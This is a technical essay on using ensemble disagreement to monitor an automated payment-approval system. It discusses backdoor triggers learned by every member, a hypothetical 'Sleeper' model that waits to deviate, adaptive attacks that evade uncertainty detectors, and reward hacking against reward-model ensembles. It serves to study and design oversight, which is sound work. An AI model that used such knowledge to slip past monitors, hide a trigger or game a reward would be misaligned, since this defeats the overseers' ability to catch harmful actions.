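An ensemble trained on the same poisoned data may learn the trigger in every member. If each of five networks independently has a 95 percent chance of learning it, there is a 77 percent chance that all five will. If each has a 99 percent chance, that rises to 95 percent. When the trigger appears, such a committee would vote unanimously to release the money, so disagreement would not reveal the problem. The benchmarks by Ovadia, Zhang, Mucsányi and their colleagues use corrupted or unfamiliar inputs, so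 a high rank in them is weak evidence that an ensemble would detect a trigger.

A trigger can even make a network unusually confident. STRIP, a detector that Yansong Gao and colleagues built in 2019, uses this by blending a suspect image with a series of other images. The prediction for a normal image changes from blend to blend, but a strong marker keeps producing the answer the attacker chose. Unlike a committee, which flags high disagreement, STRIP therefore flags low variation. It depends on a marker that survives blending, and a condition such as "too large for anyone to reverse" has no marker. An attacker who knows the detector can also choose inputs to defeat it, as the next section describes.

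A more promising approach is to train each member on a separate part of the records, which is the defence against poisoned data mentioned under consensus sampling. Members trained without the poisoned examples should disagree with the others when the trigger appears, though each member has less data to learn from. Splitting the records doesn't help against a Sleeper that no attacker planted, because Sleeper fits every part of the records as well as Careful does.

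## Does ensemble disagreement survive inputs chosen to defeat it?

Benchmarks for distribution shift use inputs that nobody chose to fool the committee. The clerk's office faces three problems that these benchmarks don't test. An outsider can craft a payment so that the committee will release it. An optimiser, such as a program trained to get payments approved, can drift towards payments that the committee misjudges, even if nobody intends fraud. And a committee member can behave well until deviating would do the most damage, as Sleeper does.

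### What the worst-case theorems cover

The unanimity rule protects against all three pressures because its proof allows inputs in any order and assumes only that at least one member is always right. The help-seeking imitator gives similar protection as long as the true hypothesis stays in its kept set and the outsider doesn't react to whether an action came from the program or the clerk.

The guarantee for consensus sampling also holds for any prompt on which enough members remain safe. The error bound for query by committee assumes a fixed source of inputs, so it covers none of the three pressures.

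For trained networks, the protection therefore depends on whether at least one member is right about the input the attacker picks. A network that is right about every ordinary payment can still be wrong about one crafted to fool it. If the same crafted payment fools every member, the attacker has deliberately caused a co-failure.

### Uncertainty as an alarm for attacks

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, usually too slightly for a person to notice, so that a model gets it wrong. Early detectors were based on the assumption that such inputs lie away from the training data, where a model should be uncertain. One detector ran a network 30 times with random units switched off, and flagged an image if the predictions varied too much. It caught 96 percent of digit images altered by simple methods, with under 1 percent false alarms.

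In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) first tried a stronger attack that ignored the detector, and the detector still caught 75 percent of the altered digits and 95 percent of the altered photographs. They then adapted the attack to evade the detector. Their first version failed, with 60 percent of the images caught, but their second succeeded 98 percent of the time. A detector's record against attacks that ignore it is therefore weak evidence of how it will perform against attacks designed to evade it.

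This detector used dropout, so a closer approximation to the posterior might have done better. *Attacking Bayes* (Feng, Rudner and colleagues, 2024) tested four Bayesian methods, including the reference sampler HMC. The attacker knew the whole model and could draw samples from its posterior.

The table gives their results for handwritten digits. For the detection score, half of the images were altered and the network rejected images in order of uncertainty. The score is the network's average accuracy on the images it kept, across all rejection rates. Random rejection scores about 50 percent, a perfect detector 87.5 percent, and a detector that rejects all the ordinary images first 12.5 percent.

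| Method | Accuracy, ordinary digits | Accuracy, altered digits | Detection score |
|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | 99.3% | 0.6% | 60% |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 99.4% | 0.5% | 27% |
| Variational inference over weights | 99.2% | 0.6% | 20% |
| Variational inference over functions | 99.3% | 0.6% | 18% |
| Single network | 99.3% | 1.1% | – |

Averaging over a posterior did not improve accuracy under attack. For three of the four methods, uncertainty was also misleading as a sign of attack, because the networks were more certain about altered digits than about ordinary ones. HMC kept some ability to detect attacks on digits, but its score on pictures of clothing was only 41 percent. The gap between HMC and the other methods suggests that a committee closer to the exact posterior is harder to fool, though still far from safe.

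Feng and colleagues also attacked the use of uncertainty to detect unfamiliar inputs. They altered pictures of clothing until networks trained on digits were more certain about them than about real digits. All four methods then did worse than rejecting inputs at random. A committee attacked this way would query routine payments and let the unfamiliar ones through.

Earlier papers reported that Bayesian neural networks resist attack, and one of them gave 97 percent accuracy for HMC on altered digits. After correcting errors in the published code, Feng and colleagues measured 2 percent.

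### Committees built to resist attack

Some designers have built committees so that no single alteration would fool every member. In *Adversarial Example Defenses*, He, Wei and colleagues (2017) tested one such committee of 21 digit classifiers. One classifier covered all ten digits, and the others covered smaller groups, chosen according to which digits attacks tend to confuse. For every image they tried, they found an alteration that led all the classifiers that could output a particular wrong digit to choose that digit. The alterations were on average 81 percent larger than those needed to fool a single network, but still hard to see.

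They also combined three attack detectors that other researchers had designed separately, and blocked an image if any of the three flagged it, which is another form of the unanimity rule. Defeating this combination took alterations about 60 percent larger than those needed to fool the undefended network.

In another design, each member learned to sort the ten classes into two groups, with a different split for each member. The committee could then correct a few wrong members, as an error-correcting code corrects a few wrong bits. Its designers reported 57 percent accuracy under attack. Tramèr and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, reduced this to below 5 percent. They left open whether it would help to reject every input on which the members don't all agree, though the unanimity of the specialists is a reason to doubt it.

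Pang and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Promoting Ensemble Diversity*, trained ensemble members to assign different probabilities to the wrong answers, and used this diversity to detect attacks. Tramèr and colleagues doubted the reported accuracy of 48.4 percent because several of the attacks used to measure it ran for only ten steps and probably stopped too early.

A later defence, called "ensemble everything everywhere", uses the layers of one network as its committee and shows them the image at several resolutions. In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) reduced its accuracy from 62 to 11 percent on photographs in ten classes, and from 48 to 14 percent with 100 classes. The defence had made harmful alterations hard to find but had not removed most of them. An earlier version of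 the evaluation had a bug that allowed alterations ten times larger than the agreed limit.

### Why one alteration fools many members

An outsider at the clerk's office might lack the full access to the models that all of these attackers had, but can train a similar model and attack that one instead. Carlini and Wagner trained two image classifiers on separate halves of a dataset, then altered images using full knowledge of one classifier. These images fooled the other classifier 98 percent of the time. Splitting the records between members, which is promising against poisoned data, may therefore do little against crafted inputs.

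This transfer also keeps a committee's members in agreement. Models that learn the same task from similar data tend to rely on the same features, so changing those features in an input shifts all their predictions in the same way. The three detectors that He and colleagues combined were less alike, and images made to evade one also evaded another 18 to 96 percent of the time, depending on the pair.

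A simplified calculation shows why even very different members give limited protection. Suppose a small change to a payment moves each member's score in proportion to the size of the change, and a change of size m is enough to flip any one member. If the directions that flip any two members have a cosine of c (1 for identical directions, 0 for unrelated ones), then the smallest change that flips all k members at once has size

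m · √(k / [1 + (k − 1)c])

The quantity under the root is the effective committee size, with c in place of the correlation between errors. Five members require a change 2.2 times as large as one member does if their directions are unrelated (c = 0), but only 1.2 times as large if c is 0.6.

If five members are each wrong on 1 percent of ordinary payments and their errors are independent, all five are wrong together once in ten billion payments. Independence therefore makes an accidental failure 100 million times rarer than with one member, but makes a deliberate failure only about twice as hard to produce. The formula is a rough guide because real networks are not linear, but the increases of 60 and 81 percent are of the size it predicts.

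### Reward models under optimisation

An optimiser can find a committee's mistakes without knowing anything about its members. If a committee unanimously approves one bad payment in 1,000, a program that submits 3,000 different bad payments has a 95 percent chance of getting at least one through.

The best-studied case is language models trained to score highly on a reward model, a network that predicts which answers people will prefer. Where the reward model overrates bad answers, training pushes the language model towards them, which is called reward hacking. Training against an ensemble of reward models tests whether a committee remains reliable when training exploits its errors.

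*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste et al., 2023) describes three ways to combine the members' scores: the average, the lowest score, and the average minus λ times the variance. Suppose a bad answer has a true value of 2, and four of five reward models score it 9 while the fifth scores it 2. All five score a good answer 4. The average ranks the bad answer higher, by 7.6 to 4. The lowest score ranks the good answer higher, by 4 to 2, and so does the variance-penalised average with λ = 0.5, by 4 to 3.7. But if all five models score the bad answer 9, all three methods rank it higher.

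Taking the ensemble's lowest score lets any one member block an answer, as taking the minimum does in the help-seeking imitator. This prevents overoptimisation as long as at least one member doesn't overestimate the true reward. But a good answer scores badly whenever any member underrates it.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, found that ensembles reduce reward hacking without eliminating it. They compared ensembles whose members used different random seeds in pretraining, when a model learns from general text, with ensembles whose members differed only in their seeds for fine-tuning, when the model learns to score answers. The ensembles with different pretraining seeds generalised better, and both kinds did better than a single reward model.

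The result fits with McCoy and colleagues' BERT copies, which all started from one pretrained model and shared mistakes. But Eisenstein and colleagues found that several kinds of reward hacking survived even with separate pretraining, because every ensemble member had similar error patterns.

Pretraining several models takes a lot of compute, so later work has tried ensembles that need less. The ensemble members in *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) share one network but have separate final layers, and the method uses their lowest score. *UMM-RM* (2025) cites a comparison in which ensembles of LoRA adapters resisted reward hacking better than ensembles of final layers. This is more evidence that ensembles protect better against reward hacking when their members share less.

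Even ensemble members from different model families can fail together. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a Qwen model was trained to solve school mathematics problems, with the average approval of four evaluators as its reward: itself and models from the Llama, SmolLM and Mistral families. Its accuracy improved at first, but with longer training it fell while the reward kept rising. Averaging clearly failed here, but the experiment did not test a veto, because a single dissenting evaluator could not have blocked a wrong solution.

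Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, show why disagreement gives no warning of such failures. They divide each judge's error into a part c that all judges share and a part u of its own. If these parts are independent and there are J judges,

variance of the average score's error = Var(c) + Var(u)/J

average disagreement = [(J − 1)/J] · Var(u)

The second formula omits the shared error, and no other calculation on the scores can recover it. If five judges all score an answer 9, it may be worth 9, or it may be worth 2 with every judge overrating it by 7. The scores are the same in both cases, so the office needs an outside check to tell them apart. It has to query the clerk about some payments on which the committee agrees.

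They also bound the effect of search. If a program picks the highest-scoring of K answers, the committee overrates the chosen answer on average by at most

√(2v · ln K)

plus an offset that is the same for every answer to that prompt. Here v measures the spread of the average score's error. Increasing K from 32 to about a million only doubles this bound.

The theorem assumes that large errors are no more common than under a bell curve with variance v. A Sleeper's error is zero on almost every input and huge on one. For a shared error that occurs once in a million inputs, v has to be about 36,000 times the error's actual variance for the assumption to hold. A designer who estimated v from ordinary payments would get a bound that is far too low.

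In their experiment, five judges scored 32 solutions to each of 120 school mathematics problems. Choosing the solution with the highest average score gave a correct answer for 10 percent of the problems, compared with 7.5 percent for the best single judge. A perfect judge would have reached 37 percent. None of five alternatives to averaging, including ranking solutions by their lowest score, clearly did better. The model that wrote the solutions was right only 3 percent of the time, so the test had little power to distinguish between the rules.

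*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that training on a reward model close to the true reward also increases true reward, and derives how quickly an ensemble average gets closer to the true reward as members are added. This explains why averaging helps, but averaging cancels only the errors that members don't share.

### Refusing to answer

A learner can refuse to classify adversarial inputs. Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020) proved in *Beyond Perturbations* that this can work even if an attacker who knows everything about the classifier replaces any of the test inputs with arbitrary ones. Their algorithm, Rejectron, takes n labelled training examples and a batch of n unlabelled test inputs.

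1. Train a classifier h that fits the training labels.
2. Find a rule in the hypothesis class that agrees with h on every training example and disagrees with it on as many of the remaining test inputs as possible.
3. If they disagree on more than a fraction ε of the batch, reject every input on which they disagree and return to step 2. Otherwise, stop and use h on the remaining inputs.

The rule in step 2 serves the same purpose as the critic that Detectron trains, but this algorithm has a proven limit on errors. If the inputs that h still accepts and gets wrong made up more than a fraction ε of the batch, the true rule would itself disagree with h often enough to continue the loop. The algorithm rarely rejects ordinary inputs because the rules must agree with h on all the training examples. It needs the whole batch because an attacker who found one mistake could otherwise repeat it thousands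 of times.

The proof assumes that the true rule is in the class, the labels are correct, and the same rule applies to the test inputs. For a class of VC dimension d, the share of wrong answers in the batch and the share of ordinary inputs rejected are each at most about

√((2d/n) · log₂ 2n)

With d = 10, this is 17 percent for 10,000 examples and 2 percent for a million. Goldwasser and colleagues also proved that no learner can beat the order of √(d/n) on every class. If the best rule is wrong on a fraction η of inputs, errors and rejections can't be kept below the order of √η, which is 10 percent when η is 1 percent.

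Rejectron repeats its search at most 1/ε times. Each search must find the rule with the fewest errors on a weighted set of training and test examples, and gradient descent is not guaranteed to find that rule for a deep network.

The search can also miss Sleeper because it permits some error. If h is Sleeper and one of the batch's 10,000 payments is a large transfer, Careful disagrees with h on only one ten-thousandth of the batch, so the search stops and the transfer goes through. Lowering ε below 1/n would catch the transfer, but it would also push the limit on rejected ordinary payments, which grows roughly as d/(nε), above 100 percent.

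Payments usually arrive one at a time, as inputs do in *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention* (Goel, Hanneke and colleagues, 2023). In that paper's setting, an attacker can insert any number of inputs into a random stream, and the learner sees the correct label after each round. The learner is penalized for wrong answers and for abstaining on ordinary inputs, but not for abstaining on inserted ones.

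The unanimity rule makes no mistakes in this setting. It also abstains on at most about 2 log T ordinary inputs over T rounds if the rule to be learned is a single threshold. But for a rule such as "hold payments between these two amounts", it may abstain on a large share of ordinary inputs however long it runs.

Goel, Hanneke and colleagues therefore use a finer measure than disagreement: the probability that the version space can still label k random inputs in every possible way. For each new input, the learner computes what this probability would become under each of the two possible labels. If both labels would leave at least 60 percent of it, the learner abstains. Otherwise, it predicts the label that would leave more, so each mistake removes at least 40 percent of the remaining probability, which limits the number of mistakes.

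A learner that knows the distribution of ordinary inputs makes on the order of d² log T mistakes and at most 6d wrong abstentions. For d = 5 and T = 10,000 payments, that is a few hundred mistakes and at most 30 wrong abstentions. The analysis does not cover running time, which could be prohibitive. In this example, the algorithm tracks probabilities as small as 10⁻²⁰, far too small to estimate by drawing random inputs.

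In practice nobody knows the exact distribution of ordinary inputs. Yu and Blanchard (2026), in *Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions*, removed the need to know it when attackers choose their inputs in advance. Over T rounds, ignoring constants and logarithms, their learner makes at most T^(3a) mistakes and d² · T^(1−a) wrong abstentions, where the designer picks a between 0 and 1/3. If a is 1/4, both bounds grow as T^(3/4), more slowly than the number of rounds. For some classes, including linear classifiers, they extended the result to attackers who react to the learner's answers, but the general case is open.

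They also proved that avoiding mistakes can require many abstentions. For one simple class with a VC dimension of 1, and any a between 0 and 1, some attacker forces every learner to make either T^a/32 expected mistakes or T^(1−a)/2 expected wrong abstentions. Over a million payments, keeping expected mistakes just below one can therefore require about 16,000 wrong abstentions. Keeping them below 1/32, which an office might want if one mistake could be the large transfer, can require 500,000.

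## Does querying where an ensemble disagrees beat random sampling?

Each query takes some of a labeler's time, so a committee needs to choose better queries than random sampling does. In theory, query by committee can need exponentially fewer labels than random sampling, but the proof assumes exact posterior draws, which deep ensembles don't provide. Researchers in active learning, the study of how a learner should choose which examples to have labeled, have therefore compared the two methods experimentally. Querying by disagreement beat random sampling in most early tests, but its advantage shrank or disappeared when the networks were better trained.

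### The standard experiment

Most studies follow the same steps.

1. Label a small random starting set and treat the remaining data as an unlabelled pool.
2. Train a network or a committee on the labelled set.
3. Score the inputs in the pool with an acquisition rule, and label a batch of the highest-scoring ones.
4. Retrain on the larger labelled set and measure accuracy on separate test data.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the labelling budget runs out.

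The control run picks each batch at random. In one test, Beluch, Genewein and colleagues started with 500 photographs and added 2,000 in each batch (*The power of ensembles for active learning in image classification*).

| Rule | What it picks |
|---|---|
| Variation ratio | Inputs on which the largest share of members vote against the most popular answer |
| BALD | Inputs with the highest mutual information |
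| BatchBALD | The batch whose answers together carry the most information |
| Core-set | Inputs that leave nothing in the pool far from a labelled example |
| BADGE | Inputs that would change the network a lot, each in a different way |

If five members split three to two, the variation ratio is 1 − 3/5, or 0.4. The score that Houlsby and colleagues derived is usually called BALD. Core-set and BADGE need only one network. BADGE calculates how the network's last layer would change if its top prediction were correct, then picks inputs for which these changes are large and point in different directions. *Calibrated Uncertainty Sampling for Active Learning* (2025) still uses the last four rules in the table as comparisons.

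### Why the top of the list repeats itself

Labelling one input at a time would mean retraining after every label, so researchers label in batches. A batch of the inputs with the highest disagreement scores can waste most of its labels on near-duplicates. Suppose four equally weighted ensemble members evaluate a pool of ten nearly identical transfers and one refund.

| Member | Each of the ten transfers | Refund |
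|---|---|---|
| 1 | Hold | Hold |
| 2 | Hold | Release |
| 3 | Release | Release |
| 4 | Release | Release |

BALD scores each transfer at 1 bit and the refund at 0.81 bits, so it picks two transfers for a batch of two. The second answer adds nothing, because any member that was right about the first transfer is also right about the second. One transfer and the refund would yield 1.5 bits. A batch of ten would contain only transfers and still yield only 1 bit.

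Andreas Kirsch and colleagues introduced BatchBALD in 2019 to fix this. It applies the mutual information formula to the whole batch:

I(batch) = H(average joint prediction) − average of H(each member's joint prediction)

This gives a pair of transfers 1 bit and the mixed pair 1.5 bits, so the rule selects the mixed pair. An exact calculation has to include every combination of answers. Ten classes and a batch of ten produce ten billion combinations, so larger batches require an estimate.

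### The early gains

*Deep Bayesian Active Learning with Image Data* (Gal, Islam and Ghahramani, 2017) used Monte Carlo dropout as the committee. It started with 20 handwritten digits and added ten at a time.

| Rule | Labels to reach 10% error | Labels to reach 5% error |
|---|---|---|
| Variation ratio | 120 | 295 |
| BALD | 145 | 335 |
| Entropy of the average prediction | 165 | 355 |
| Standard deviation among members | 230 | 695 |
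| Random | 255 | 835 |

BALD needed 60 percent fewer labels than random sampling to reach 5 percent error. The entropy of the average prediction, which mixes disagreement with the members' own uncertainty, did almost as well, but the standard deviation, which measures only disagreement, needed only 17 percent fewer. The best rule in the table, the variation ratio, was calculated as one minus the highest average probability, so it measured low confidence rather than disagreement. The results support querying uncertain inputs, but they don't show that disagreement is the reason it works.

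Beluch and colleagues trained ensembles of five deep networks to classify small photographs. The ensembles reached 85 percent accuracy with 7,053 labels when they queried where their members' votes disagreed, 27 percent fewer than the 9,613 they needed with random sampling. A single network needed 9,959 labels when it queried where its own prediction had high entropy, 25 percent fewer than the 13,300 it needed with random sampling. Most of the ensembles' advantage over the single network therefore came from their higher accuracy, which they also had with random sampling.

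Another of their tests does suggest that the ensemble chose better images than dropout did. When they trained a dropout network on the images the ensemble had picked, the network performed almost as well as the ensemble.

### Better training narrows the gap

Several of these early experiments trained networks without data augmentation (adding altered copies of each image). Mittal, Tatarchenko and colleagues (2019) repeated the comparison with and without it in *Parting with Illusions about Deep Active Learning*. Without augmentation, the best active method beat random sampling by 3.2 percentage points at sorting photographs into ten classes. With augmentation, every method was much more accurate, and all the active methods finished within 0.4 points of one another.

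They also tried semi-supervised learning, which trains on the unlabelled pool as well as the labelled images. With labels for 5,000 randomly chosen images, it nearly matched the accuracy that active learning reached with 20,000.

Munjal, Hayat and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Robust and Reproducible Active Learning Using Neural Networks*, tested query rules that included a committee of five networks. Over 25 runs, five on each of five starting sets, no rule differed significantly from random sampling. Accuracy varied between runs with a standard deviation of 1 to 2.5 points, so a rule could easily gain a point by luck in a single run. They also found two earlier papers whose random baselines differed by 13 points under the same settings, and a weak baseline can make almost any rule look good.

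Better training saved more labels than querying did. Munjal and colleagues reached 86.2 percent accuracy by labeling a random 20 percent of the data and training with augmentation and averaged weights from several stages of training. Without these techniques, labeling a random 40 percent of the data gave 82.6 percent.

Active learning can still be useful. Werner, Schmidt-Thieme and Yalavarthi (2025), in *The Role of Active Learning in Modern Machine Learning*, repeated each experiment 20 times on three image sets. Active learning alone improved average accuracy over the run by only 1 to 4 percent relative to random sampling, while augmentation and pretraining improved it by up to 60 percent. When added to the best training method, some active rules still beat random sampling by a small, statistically significant margin. The consistent winners were BADGE, Galaxy, and margin sampling, which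 queries where a network's top two answers are closest, and none of these rules needs a committee.

Werner and colleagues also cite a 2023 benchmark by Carsten Lüth and colleagues, who found that differences between the rules shrink with better training and that core-set can do no better than random sampling, or even worse. The amount of computing needed remains high, because labelling 500 images at a time meant 20 to 60 rounds of training, and a committee of five would need five times as much.

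### Budget, reuse and rare cases

With very few labels, uncertainty scores may mislead because they come from a poorly trained model. Mittal and colleagues tested this by adding 250 labels at a time, up to 2,000. Semi-supervised learning with randomly chosen examples did best. Without semi-supervised learning, only the ensemble vote beat random sampling, and only slightly. They suspect that active selection makes the labelled set too unlike the real data, but they didn't test this. The dropout committee of Gal and colleagues reduced the number of labels needed, even though it worked with fewer labels overall, but it was tested on handwritten digits, which are much easier to learn than photographs.

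Labels are also often reused to train models other than the one used to choose them. In 2019 David Lowell, Zachary Lipton and Byron Wallace reported that examples chosen using one language-processing model could train a later model worse than randomly chosen examples would. Munjal and colleagues found that even the optimiser mattered. They used one network to choose images unlike those already labelled, then trained a second network on them. With one optimiser, training on these images gave a score of 79.6 percent, against 77.3 for random images, but with another optimiser the scores were 83.8 and 84.1.

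Querying where an ensemble disagrees can have an advantage over random sampling when classes are imbalanced. Beluch and colleagues used eye photographs, 19 percent of which showed a disease that needed referral. After four rounds, the ensemble had found 74.7 percent of the diseased images in the pool, compared with 30.6 percent for random sampling. This is the most encouraging result for the clerk's office, but the starting set already contained about 190 diseased eyes, whereas the clerk's records contain no large transfers.

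Munjal and colleagues got a less favourable result with 100 classes of very unequal size. Random sampling did better for the first two rounds, and a dropout committee overtook it in the third. They already gave rare classes extra weight in training, which may have reduced the benefit of choosing which examples to label.

A simple rule can sometimes improve on plain random sampling. *Finally Outshining the Random Baseline* (2026) covers three-dimensional medical scans, which are mostly background. Directing about two-thirds of the random choices to the structures of interest raised the final score on one dataset from 80.3 to 86.7 out of 100. The clerk's office could similarly use a fixed share of its queries on unusually large payments, and a committee should have to beat that rule as well as plain random sampling.

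Disagreement can also lead a learner to questions it can't learn from. *Mind Your Outliers!* (Karamcheti, Krishna and colleagues, 2021) tested active learning on systems that answer questions about pictures, using five models and four datasets. Many active learning methods failed to beat random selection. They tended to select groups of questions that the models could not learn to answer, such as those that required reading text in the image or outside knowledge. When the researchers removed more of these questions from the pool, active learning saved more labels.

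Results outside the standard image sets are mixed too. *Active Learning for Biodiversity Monitoring* (2026), a review, describes a comparison of seven rules for choosing which environmental recordings to label. Margin sampling was the only rule that never beat the random baseline, although it was one of Werner and colleagues' three consistent winners. A rule's success on photographs is therefore weak evidence of how well it will work on payments.

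### Choosing which preferences to ask about

Labels for reward models are expensive because people have to compare pairs of answers. In 2017 Paul Christiano and colleagues trained simulated robots and Atari game players from human comparisons of short video clips. They asked people to compare the pairs of clips for which predictions varied most across an ensemble of reward predictors. According to Gleave and Irving's count in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* (2022), this saved labels in about three-quarters of the tasks, but it made results worse in some of the others.

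Gleave and Irving tried a similar rule on language models that judge summaries. They repeatedly drew 16 pairs of summaries at random and requested a label for the pair with the highest variance among the ensemble's predictions, until they had 4,096 labels. This did no better than random sampling.

To find out why, Gleave and Irving trained a reward model on all the human labels and treated its predictions as the truth. The rank correlation between an ensemble's disagreement and its actual error was 0.36 at best, so disagreement explained about 13 percent of the variation in error. Larger ensembles did somewhat better, and the best result came from one with 42 members. Gleave and Irving suspect that the members were too alike because they all started from one pretrained model. There was also little to gain from choosing comparisons carefully, since a model of the main size they tested agreed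 with the human labels only 62 percent of the time even after training on all 92,858 comparisons.

A result from Google DeepMind looks far better. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) added 100 small output networks to one reward model. For each prompt, the language model generated 16 answers, and the system queried the pair on which the 100 predictions varied most. With fewer than 20,000 comparisons, the method matched ordinary training on 200,000.

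Part of that tenfold saving comes from updating both models after every batch, whereas the ordinary method collected all its comparisons before training the language model. A fairer control, which updated both models in the same way but asked about random pairs, also did much better than the ordinary method. Asghari and colleagues don't report how many labels disagreement saved relative to this control. They also project a thousandfold saving at one million comparisons, an extrapolation well beyond their data. A larger model simulated all the human choices.

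Disagreement still improved on the control even though all 100 output networks shared one language model, which is a problem for Gleave and Irving's explanation. One possible reason is that each output network included a fixed random part, which can keep the networks' predictions different where there are no data. Another is that the questions came from sixteen new answers, which make 120 possible pairs. Gleave and Irving chose from existing pairs and warned that this might understate the benefit.

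The most uncertain pair may also be a poor choice for training a language model. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) compared rules for choosing pairs of answers from 30 language models. Suppose a small ensemble predicts a quality of 8 ± 1 for one answer and 3 ± 1 for another, and 5 ± 2 for both answers in a second pair. A pure uncertainty rule picks the second pair, because either answer could be better. The paper's DeltaUCB rule picks the first pair, because it has the largest plausible gap in quality, 9 − 2 = 7 compared with 7 − 3 = 4 for the second.

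| Rule | Gain in the language model's score | Gain in the reward model's score |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.046 | 0.278 |
| Pure uncertainty | 0.016 | 0.297 |
| DeltaUCB | 0.120 | 0.339 |

Choosing comparisons by uncertainty alone produced a clearly worse language model than random sampling did. It gave the reward model a small lead, just below the 0.02 that Melikidze and colleagues treat as significant. They explain that a language model learns more from a clear contrast than from two answers of similar quality. With DeltaUCB or a related rule, 5,000 to 10,000 comparisons gave better language models than 60,000 random ones. These rules needed far fewer comparisons, but mainly because they look for quality gaps, and a language model again supplied the labels.

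*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found no consistent benefit from active selection on language models of up to 7 billion parameters, and each round took about 20 times as long as with random selection. The selection rule used one model's uncertainty, so the study does not directly test a committee. Active selection did help when training a small Gemma model to be harmless, where some runs with random selection badly damaged the model's general abilities. With one judge, random selection lowered its benchmark scores by 9.6 points on average (standard deviation 15.9), whereas active selection left them almost unchanged.

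Better selection rules may still appear. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) gives a method with a proven limit on the number of labels and reports consistent improvements over earlier rules.

### What average accuracy leaves out

Almost all of these experiments judge a query rule by its average performance. *Improved Algorithm for Deep Active Learning under Imbalance via Optimal Separation* (2023) describes the ultimate goal of deep active learning as high predictive accuracy from as few labels as possible. That goal suits a photo classifier, but average accuracy, like regret, gives a wrongly released transfer the same weight as a misfiled invoice.

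In active learning, a label is useful only if it improves the model, but the clerk's answer to a query about a live payment prevents the loss even if the model learns nothing from it. The unlearnable questions that hurt Karamcheti and colleagues' models could therefore be worth sending to a person.

Suppose one payment in a million is a large transfer that the system would wrongly release, and the loss is worth a million of the clerk's answers. If the system queries a share q of payments and misses a share m of the large transfers, the expected cost per million payments, measured in answers, is

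1,000,000 × q + 1,000,000 × m

| Policy | Payments queried | Large transfers missed | Cost in answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never query | 0% | 100% | 1,000,000 |
| Query at random | 1% | 99% | 1,000,000 |
| Query on disagreement, with a good member usually present | 1% | 10% | 110,000 |
| Query on disagreement, with every member wrong | 1% | 100% | 1,010,000 |

An accuracy score could hardly distinguish these policies. Random querying only breaks even here, so a committee with a good member can easily beat it. But a committee whose members all make the same mistake does worse than random querying because it never queries the transfer.

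A better experiment could adapt the one suggested for language models, which tests committees on payments where Careful and Sleeper differ. Some of these payments should be obviously unusual and others nearly routine, since disagreement may catch only the unusual ones. Every rule would have the same query budget, and the rules compared would include querying where a single network is least confident and simply querying the largest payments. The main result would be the share of harmful payments that each rule queried before the system acted. Researchers should also report the worst training run, because a few bad runs can cause most of the damage, as in the Gemma test.

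To show with 95 percent confidence that a rule misses fewer than 1 percent of harmful payments, experimenters would have to test it on about 300 of them and see no misses. If one payment in a million is harmful, they would have to wait for about 300 million payments. They could instead add harmful payments to the test data at a higher rate, keep the query threshold they had set on ordinary payments, and use the real rate when calculating the cost. They would also have to withhold the answers to queries from training during the test. Otherwise the committee would learn from the first few what a large transfer looks like, and the experiment would no longer measure whether it can catch one without having seen any before.
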